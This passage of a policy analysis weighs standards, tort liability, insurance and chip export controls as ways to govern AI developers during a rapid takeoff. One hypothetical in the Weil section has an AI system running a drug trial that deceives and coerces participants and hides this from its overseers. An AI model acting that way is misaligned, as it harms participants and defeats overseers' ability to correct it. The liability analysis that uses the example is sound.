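NIST had started looking for a replacement 18 months earlier, in January 1997. It invited designs from anyone in the world and published 15 of them for other cryptographers to attack. In October 2000 it chose a Belgian design, which it adopted in November 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Meanwhile, users could strengthen DES by applying it three times with different keys.

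NIST kept its authority partly because people still needed a common encryption method. Two banks can't exchange encrypted messages unless they use the same one, and federal agencies had to use a method the government approved. The failure was gradual and predictable, so NIST could start on a successor before the public demonstration and offer a stopgap afterwards. The open competition also helped, because letting anyone examine the candidates and the published attacks on them answered the old suspicion about the NSA. NIST's reputation arguably suffered more in 2013, when leaked documents suggested that the NSA had put a back door in a random number generator NIST had standardised. No rival had overtaken that standard, but people could no longer trust how NIST had arrived at it.

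An AI standards body could copy the open competition that produced AES, but it would struggle to predict as accurately when a safeguard will fail. Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The shortest AES key is 72 bits longer than a DES key, so if the cost of trying keys halved every 18 months, the extra length would provide 108 years of protection against this kind of attack. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI model's safeguards.

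Suppose a standard required safeguards strong enough to remain adequate through ten doublings of software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency has recently doubled every three months. At that pace, the safeguards would remain adequate for two and a half years. At the pace Davidson and Houlden expect just after AI takes over all AI research, the safeguards would remain adequate for less than four months.

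### Standards during takeoff

The table applies the response-time test to the European examples. It uses Gan's illustrative path for AI progress, stretched or compressed to fit each takeoff length, and again assumes a measure must be in force by the time AI has made half its total gain.

| Measure | Time needed | Latest start, 60-month takeoff | Latest start, 18-month takeoff | Latest start, 4-month takeoff |
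|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law with standards, as for high-risk AI | 79 months | 29 months before takeoff | 64 months before | 76 months before |
| First harmonised standard under an existing law | 41 months | Month 9 | 26 months before | 38 months before |
| Approval of a finished draft | 11.5 months | Month 39 | Month 4 | 8 months before |
| Code of practice | 9 months | Month 41 | Month 6 | 6 months before |

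Formal standards can work in a slow takeoff if governments request them near the beginning. The standards would then have time to gain the backing of insurers and large customers, and a takeoff lasting a decade would leave time to replace a standard that failed. Replacing DES took almost five years, so a takeoff only slightly longer than that would leave almost no time to discover that a standard had failed before replacing it.

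In a medium takeoff, a code of practice is more realistic than a new harmonised standard, and an almost finished draft is much more useful than a new request. An outdated standard could also do harm. A company that followed it would keep the presumption of conformity until the Commission withdrew the listing, so regulators would have to prove that a system meeting the standard was unsafe. Standards that expire unless renewed would reduce this risk.

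No new standard or code on these timetables would be finished during a fast takeoff. Requirements already in force could still guide a developer that wanted to be careful, especially if they called for stronger safeguards as capabilities rose. They would do little to restrain a developer that kept its best model for internal use, because it would not need a certificate to show customers or a presumption of conformity to sell the model.

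## When does legal liability change what developers do?

People harmed by a model can sue its developer even if the developer never sold the model, so liability can cover internal use that product rules miss.

Liability can deter developers from taking risks before any harm occurs and compensate victims afterwards. It deters a developer only if the developer expects to pay for accidents and minds paying enough to take precautions. It compensates victims only if they can prove their case in a working court and the developer has enough money to pay them. A takeoff can undermine one of these functions and leave the other intact.

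### How much care a developer will pay for

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses what is now the standard economic model of deterrence. Someone who might cause an accident chooses how much to spend on care so as to minimise

x + p(x)L

where x is the spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and L is the damages. The developer keeps adding care until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected damages.

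Suppose a new model has a 4 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $40 billion of harm, and each $100 million of safety work halves that chance. The table shows how much each halving saves three developers in expected damages.

| Safety work | Remaining chance of accident | Can pay $40 billion | Has only $10 billion | Can pay, but expects takeoff to end before any judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
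| First $100 million | 2% | $800 million | $200 million | $80 million |
| Second | 1% | $400 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| Third | 0.5% | $200 million | $50 million | $20 million |
| Fourth | 0.25% | $100 million | $25 million | $10 million |
| Fifth | 0.125% | $50 million | $12.5 million | $5 million |

The developer that can pay in full takes four safety steps, the last of which only breaks even. The developer with $10 billion can't lose more than it has, so it stops after two steps, leaving the chance of an accident four times as high as it would be after four. Lawyers call such a company "judgment proof". Shavell's example is a person with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000.

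The third developer can pay the damages but counts each dollar owed after takeoff as ten cents today. That discount is plausible, because a company that can double its money every year by buying chips would value a payment due in 40 months at about ten cents on the dollar. The developer might also discount damages because it expects takeoff to leave it either bankrupt or so rich that $40 billion hardly matters. Even the first step of safety work then costs more than it saves, so fear of liability doesn't lead the developer to do any. It may still be careful for other reasons, such as its reputation or its staff's own survival.

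### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants liability to be the main way of governing advanced AI. His paper *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) proposes two changes to American law.

Weil's first change is strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm its system causes even if it was careful. American law already applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Under negligence, the more common rule, the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts would have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that even its developers don't know how to make safe, and developers would have little reason to do more than follow established practice.

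The second change concerns harms too large for anyone to pay for. Weil would have courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have been a catastrophe. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

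The proposal doesn't require the government to know how to make AI safe. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil imagines a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction and waits six months for better safety tools. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion. If each month of delay costs $3 billion, the wait costs $18 billion. A developer that had to bear the full expected cost would wait if waiting reduced the risk by about a quarter.

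### What could go wrong with it

Punitive damages, like ordinary ones, can exceed what a developer is able to pay. The $2 billion award in the drug trial matches the risk only if every deployment that dangerous leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the award has to be $20 billion to have the same effect, and many developers couldn't pay that either.

Strict liability can also be the weaker rule for a developer with limited assets. Shavell shows that negligence gives a stronger incentive, because someone who takes reasonable care escapes liability altogether. Suppose the developer in the table has $25 billion and the courts regard all four steps as reasonable care. Under strict liability it takes three steps and expects to pay $425 million in total, including damages. Under negligence it takes all four, because they cost $400 million and free it from liability. A developer with $10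 billion would stop at two steps under either rule. Negligence has this advantage only if courts can specify what reasonable care requires, and Weil doubts that they can do this for advanced AI.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises several objections to the punitive damages. They would be a new use of such awards and might violate the constitutional right to due process, since courts are wary of punitive damages that are many times the harm, and in the drug trial they are 200 times the harm. Jury awards would also give developers a noisy signal about which risks to reduce. Weil agrees that current law usually requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement. Weil replies to the objection about noise that developers respond to the award they expect, so errors matter little unless juries are biased in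 one direction. A regulator would have to estimate the same risks before any system had failed.

A developer might also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and would tie damages to how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The rule is sensible, but a jury would have to judge something AI researchers disagree about.

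Weil concedes that the proposal works badly if small warning accidents are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to expect that. A fast takeoff may be one, because it leaves less time for such accidents to happen. If suitable accidents happen twice a year on average, the chance of none is about 5 per cent during an 18-month takeoff and 51 per cent during a four-month one. Accidents could become more frequent as companies rely more on AI, or rarer in public if the most capable models stay inside the laboratory. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face resembles the cases Weil has in mind, so some warnings may come before takeoff begins.

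Victims also have to prove causation. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Some causes of harm are too indirect for a court to recognise. In another of Weil's examples, Chinese laboratories learn from a model that Meta has released, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and its next system causes an accident. No court would hold Meta liable. Liability therefore does little to reduce the pressure developers put on each other, which would probably grow during a takeoff.

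Courts are slow to settle new rules, so Weil wants legislatures to write them in advance. Weil argues that "the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards" influences companies. A statute would tell developers sooner what they might owe, but the third developer in the table would still do nothing because it would not have to pay any sooner.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make developers pay for risk before harm occurs. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover a model, or raise enough money to cover itself, could not deploy it.

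In the earlier example, a fair premium would be $1.6 billion with no safety work and $100 million after four steps. Because the premium is due before deployment, each step would save all three developers as much as it saves the one that can pay damages in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the government has to make such insurance compulsory because a judgment-proof company has no incentive to buy it. For example, if Shavell's person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

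Compulsory liability insurance can make developers more careful, but the insurer has to be able to see how careful a developer is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. Regular audits would help insurers judge a developer's care, but METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still left some important questions open.

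Insurers also have to expect to pay claims. If they too believe no court will enforce their policies after takeoff, competition will push premiums down and the developer's discount will return. A government could prevent this by setting minimum premiums. It would also have to apply the insurance requirement to internal use, because a developer that uses its AI only inside the company might otherwise not need a policy.

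Limited coverage is another problem. Weil said on the AXRP podcast that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, enough to cover roughly a thousand deaths at the value regulators place on a life.

### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when companies would not build nuclear power stations without a limit on what an accident could cost them. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the resulting system. Each plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing above that, and Congress decides whether to pay the rest.

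Price-Anderson makes compensation easier to get because reactor owners must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove fault. The largest set of claims so far followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and cost about $71 million. But the Act's limit on liability could be far too low for a worse accident. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded $90 billion, while the limit for a similar American accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Payment could also be slow, since owners contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor each year and would need more than six years to pay in full.

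*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes adapting nuclear liability rules to AI. Developers of the most capable models would be strictly liable for defined catastrophes, up to a cap, and victims could not sue anyone else. The cap and the single defendant would make the risk easier to insure. Weil opposes this approach because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. A cap would spare developers part of the cost of the accidents that most need deterring.

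Weil has the stronger argument on deterrence, but Price-Anderson is better at compensating victims. Its pooling would also be harder to set up for AI than for nuclear power, because there are so few frontier developers. Five of them would have to contribute $3 billion each to match the reactor owners' $15 billion, and $200 billion each to cover a $1 trillion catastrophe.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers fees based on the risk they create. A fee deters developers from taking risks as soon as it is due, even if the eventual damage would be too great for anyone to repair. The paper acknowledges that governments, like developers, could not pay damages for human extinction.

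### Lawsuits against AI companies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI (ABA Journal, *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*). His mother sued that October (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The judge let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several other families' cases without admitting liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). They settled 23 months after Setzer's death, before any court had ruled on who was responsible.

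Character.AI changed its product sooner. In October 2025, as lawsuits mounted, it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating chatbots' effects on children, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Still, the ban suggests that a company can respond to the threat of liability before a court rules. The change took a year, though, and excluding some young users is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead during takeoff.

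The cases against OpenAI have moved slowly. Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to Edelson PC (2026), his family's law firm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that his parents sued on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had become a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the case with eleven others, over the Raines' objection, and paused all twelve until a trial judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) shows that in August 2026, almost sixteen months after Adam's death, the court was still approving which lawyers would lead the families' side.

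US states have also begun suing OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. The eight states also cite the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If Iowa's claim succeeds, liability will cover conduct before release, which the European Union's AI Act may not cover.

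Courts can act much faster when a plaintiff asks for an order instead of money. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Four days later a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order was easy to grant because OpenAI had already suspended the account, whereas a judge would need far more evidence to stop a training run.

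### European liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. A judge can order a developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. The judge can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. This should help people harmed by AI systems that even experts struggle to explain.

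The directive exists mainly to compensate consumers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. In most circumstances, a developer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be most useful to developers of the newest models. The directive has taken 50 months from proposal to application, longer than any fast takeoff and most medium ones.

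The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive on the same day in September 2022. It would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, for example by letting courts presume that a developer's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each member state's national law.

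### Napster and Grokster

American record companies won most of their important lawsuits over file-sharing but failed to stop it. Napster, which launched in June 1999, kept a central index of songs that users could copy directly from one another's computers. Record companies sued that December. An appeals court largely upheld an injunction against Napster in February 2001, and the service shut down that July, 19 months after the lawsuit began.

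By then programmers had written systems that needed no central index. Grokster and a rival company distributed software that searched users' computers directly, and two courts held that the companies were not liable for what people copied. In June 2005 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of encouraging infringement. Grokster closed that November, four years after the film and music companies sued it. But people had already downloaded more than 100 million copies of the two companies' software, and the programs kept working. Many users had moved to BitTorrent, an open file-sharing method that no company has to run. The record industry sued tens of thousands of individuals, with little lasting effect.

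Liability worked well against Napster, which had central servers, but it changed where people copied files more than how much they copied. A frontier developer is more like Napster because it has a large business and data centres that a court can find, while an open-weight model is more like BitTorrent once people have downloaded it. The BitTorrent comparison isn't exact, because training a leading model is so expensive that someone identifiable must have paid for it. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the original developer liable if terrorists used a modified version to build a weapon, but that developer may be abroad or have too little money to pay.

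### Deterrence and compensation at different speeds

Deterrence is strongest in a slow takeoff. Even a case as long as Grokster's would finish within five years, so developers would see others pay and would have to plan for having to pay too. Insurers could use past claims to set premiums. The main weakness would be that open-weight models spread to people and companies that victims could not easily find or that could not pay. Compensation would work for ordinary accidents but not for catastrophes that cost more than the developer and its insurer could pay.

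Whether lawsuits can deter developers during a medium takeoff depends on how long it lasts. If someone died on the first day of an 18-month takeoff and the case moved as quickly as Setzer's, it would settle five months after the takeoff ended. Deterrence would then depend on statutes already in force and on insurance premiums due before each new model. Without compulsory insurance, a developer in a close race would have good reason to give little weight to future damages. Victims could still receive compensation later, perhaps from a company much richer than any today.

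In a fast takeoff, the threat of future damages would do little to make a developer more careful. Insurance premiums would do so only if the insurer had already assessed the models the developer was about to build, or if the law required a new assessment before each one. Liability could still compensate victims after it stopped deterring developers, because victims can sue after takeoff ends. But the harm would have to be one that money can repair, and a court would have to be able to enforce its judgment against a company whose AI outperforms the best human experts in every field.

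## When do controls on computing power work?

A developer needs advanced chips even if it sells nothing and expects never to pay damages. Controls on chips can therefore cover internal use, which market access rules mostly miss, and they can work on a developer that would ignore a fine.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names three properties that make compute governable. Compute is detectable because large training runs take place in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because governments can keep people from getting advanced chips. It is quantifiable because engineers can count the chips and the operations they carry out.

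Trained models are much harder to control than computing power. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Hementions that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

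Only a few companies can make AI chips. Besides Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the industry depends on a handful of firms that make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip busy. The data centres are also hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a gigawatt site, which uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known site has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

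Governments can control compute in three ways:

- Flow controls restrict who can get new chips or the machines that make them. Export bans are the main example.
- Use controls restrict what people do with chips they already have. A government might make cloud companies identify their customers, or order a data centre to shut down.
- Training thresholds impose duties or a ban on any model whose training takes more than a set number of operations.

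### New chips and installed chips

The effect of a flow control depends on how quickly a developer would otherwise add chips. *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Suppose a developer's stock of computing power grows at that rate until a government stops all deliveries on the first day of takeoff. Suppose also, as in Gan's model, that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. The table compares this developer at the end of takeoff with one that has equally good models but kept buying chips.

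| Length of takeoff | Compute it lacks | How much slower its research is |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 26% | 14% |
| 18 months | 75% | 50% |
| 60 months | 99% | 90% |

The last row assumes that the chip industry keeps growing at this rate for five years, which would expand it nearly a hundredfold. Even with much slower growth, a flow control would matter far more in a long takeoff than in a short one.

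A software-driven takeoff lasting a few months could finish before a complete ban on new chips had much effect, but it would still need the chips already installed. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Someone who stole a copy could run it on a small machine that no government knows about. But a developer that wants the work of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers has to run many copies, which takes a large data centre.

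A control on the use of computing power can take effect almost immediately, because a data centre stops when someone turns off the electricity. Nearly all of the response time is spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The authority to act belongs to the government of the country where the chips are, which may not be the developer's home country. If a developer rents chips in Malaysia, the Malaysian government can shut them down, although the developer may be able to move the work elsewhere.

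Stopping dangerous work while leaving everything else running is harder. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, in tests where nobody was trying to hide the training. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs in a data centre are training runs, and the software is wrong about 5 per cent of each kind of job. It would catch 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. Automated research would be even harder to identify, because much of it consists of running a model, which looks much like serving customers. A government that could not see what the models were working on might have to choose between letting the research continue and cutting off every business that used the same data centre.

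A takeoff driven by better or more plentiful chips gives governments more time and more places to act, because it depends on factories and machines in several countries. Barnett thinks a way to make chips without huge factories is unlikely to emerge soon, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. But AI that could quickly design such a process would weaken flow controls everywhere.

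### How quickly a training threshold goes out of date

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A fixed threshold like this becomes a less reliable indicator of risk as developers find ways to get the same capability from less compute.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶/aᵗ after t years. If a is 3, that is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. If progress were ten times as fast, the same fall would take 2.4 months. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that full automation would initially speed up software progress eightfold, so tenfold is not an extreme assumption.

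An a of 3 is close to the 2024 estimate of 2.83 that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses for comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho makes a best guess of 10 for all training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure, but it tracks the training run that reached each level of capability with the least compute, so it may include savings from copying the leaders.

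These figures measure training compute. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, but that is mainly the price of running a model, which falls with cheaper chips and lower company margins as well as better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year and attributes only about threefold of that to better algorithms.

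The table uses Ho's best guess and range, with 3 for comparison.

| a | Compute needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall | The same fall if progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years | 4 months |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 2.5 months |
| 10 | 10²⁴ | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 50 | 4 × 10²² | 7 months | 3 weeks |

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 of them about a month. If a is 10, a thousand chips could do the job in a month after two years, and a single chip could after five. The trend may well not last that long, but if it did, a government would have to monitor individual chips, which Barnett considers infeasible.

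The computing power needed to reach a given capability may fall more slowly once a threshold becomes a binding limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over an older design was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some apparently steady progress may therefore be a by-product of larger training runs, and a cap on their size would slow it. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that *a*, the factor by which the required computing power falls each year, is only about 1.6 when data and model size stay fixed. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take almost five years. But the experiments used far smaller training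 runs than any frontier model, and a cap on compute would not stop developers from improving their data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the progress.

A fixed threshold also catches more and more models. *Trends in AI* finds that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, and Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above any fixed threshold will rise at an accelerating rate. This gives regulators a reason to raise the threshold, so that they can concentrate on a few models. They also have a reason to lower it, because smaller training runs become dangerous. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) instead proposes adjusting a limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

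The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law, but the Parliament and the member states then have three months to object. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, it falls by almost half in those three months. If progress is ten times as fast, it falls more than 300-fold over the same period.

### Ways around a training threshold

Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it work on each problem for longer, which researchers call inference scaling. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations stays below the EU's threshold whether it runs for ten seconds or ten hours on a problem. This loophole matters less if dangerous results require a lot of computation after training, because the developer would then need a large data centre that a government could monitor.

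In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10²⁶ operations, the smaller model would need 3 × 10²⁴, well under the EU's threshold. A rule could count the teacher's compute too, but a regulator would struggle to apply it to a company that had quietly collected answers from a competitor's model.

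A developer could also spread one training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the unusual traffic between sites. Both measures would extend monitoring to many more chip owners.

### Limits built into the chips

All these rules depend on measuring compute. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Chips that measured their own use could provide that check.

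The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers added the counters for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them. A more secure design would put thousands of tiny circuits on every chip, each with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop until the authority issued a new licence. Ansari's figures imply that 10,000 such circuits would take up about half a per cent of an H100's transistors.

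The owner of such a chip would still depend on the authority after the sale, so a control on the flow of chips would also control their use. Barnett proposes a simpler device that stops a chip from running until its location is verified, which would mainly help against smuggling.

On-chip metering is not ready. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Rapid growth in chip sales would help. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips less than a year old will make up 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. But the older chips would remain, and together they were enough to train every model of their day.

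Foreign buyers may also refuse chips that another government can switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

### What American controls have done to China

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, then two years old. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers nonetheless brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute but only about 3 per cent of the world's.

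The estimate combines evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains with evidence of sales inside China. Indictments and press reports allege diversions equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s, though courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, and Epoch AI's central assumption is that only about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The analyst Aqib Zakaria earlier estimated the total at 452,000. The two estimates are not independent, because both draw on an estimate of smuggling in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

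Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, usually lawfully. The Commerce Department extended its controls to these rentals in November 2026, four years after the original ban. Overseas data centres serving companies from China and some other countries must now identify their users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026). The delay seems to have been partly political, since President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back restrictions on one supplier to protect relations with Beijing.

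The United States had meanwhile relaxed its flow controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption against exporting Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government then restricted the imports. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips each company could buy had to stay outside mainland China.

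AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. If the $2.4 billion covered all of those chips, it would come to only $4,000 each, so the sales figure must exclude most of them.

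Chinese manufacturers cannot easily fill the gap. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, forecast that Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Even these forecasts assumed twice the output of the highest public estimates. Export controls on chipmaking machines had left the company that makes Huawei's chips with technology that Nvidia last used in 2020.

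### Do the controls preserve a lead or speed up substitution?

McGuire concludes that the controls are working and the United States should keep them. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and McGuire expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Prices support the view that Chinese companies are short of compute. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier, though Beijing's restrictions probably account for some of the rise.

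Opponents argue that controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which will eventually leave Washington with nothing to withhold. American officials gave a related reason for allowing H200 sales, saying the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Beijing's actions are consistent with this view. It has told companies to prefer Chinese chips for running models, and James describes domestic chips taking over the Chinese market.

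McGuire dismissed China's earlier refusal of the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That explanation became less convincing when China got permission to buy better chips and restricted those too, although China may be holding out for even better ones.

Chinese companies still need foreign chips, so export controls can preserve a US lead for several years. During those years, guaranteed demand at home helps Chinese chip manufacturers improve, which makes the controls less useful later. An early takeoff would therefore favour the United States, while a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would give China the most time to catch up.

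The American lead in models is smaller than the lead in chips. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. If a is 10, a developer with equally good software and a tenth of the leader's training compute would reach the same capability a year later. A shorter lag suggests that Chinese developers also benefit from distillation, rented chips or concentrating their compute on a few models.

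These methods of catching up might fail during takeoff if the leader kept its best models and software to itself, because nobody outside could distil or copy them. A developer with ten times as many chips as a rival and equally good software could run ten times as many AI researchers. Under the square-root assumption, it would progress about three times as fast. Export controls imposed years earlier would then affect who led the takeoff, even if new ones came too late.

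### American limits on computer exports in the 1990s

The United States had already tried to control computer exports by speed. In the 1990s it worried that foreign governments would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1994 it raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. New rules in January 1996 divided the world into four tiers. Exporters to the third tier, which included China, Russia and India, needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military customers or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian ones.

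Ordinary computers soon reached these speeds, and the government raised the civilian limit five times in 30 months.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Congress made it harder to update the controls as computers got faster. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics had sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded in late 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries. It also made the president wait 180 days before raising that threshold. In August 1999, during one of these waits, Apple launched a desktop computer fast enough to fall under the controls.

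Buyers could link many permitted computers together to do the work of a forbidden one. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged the system for controlling computer exports ineffective.

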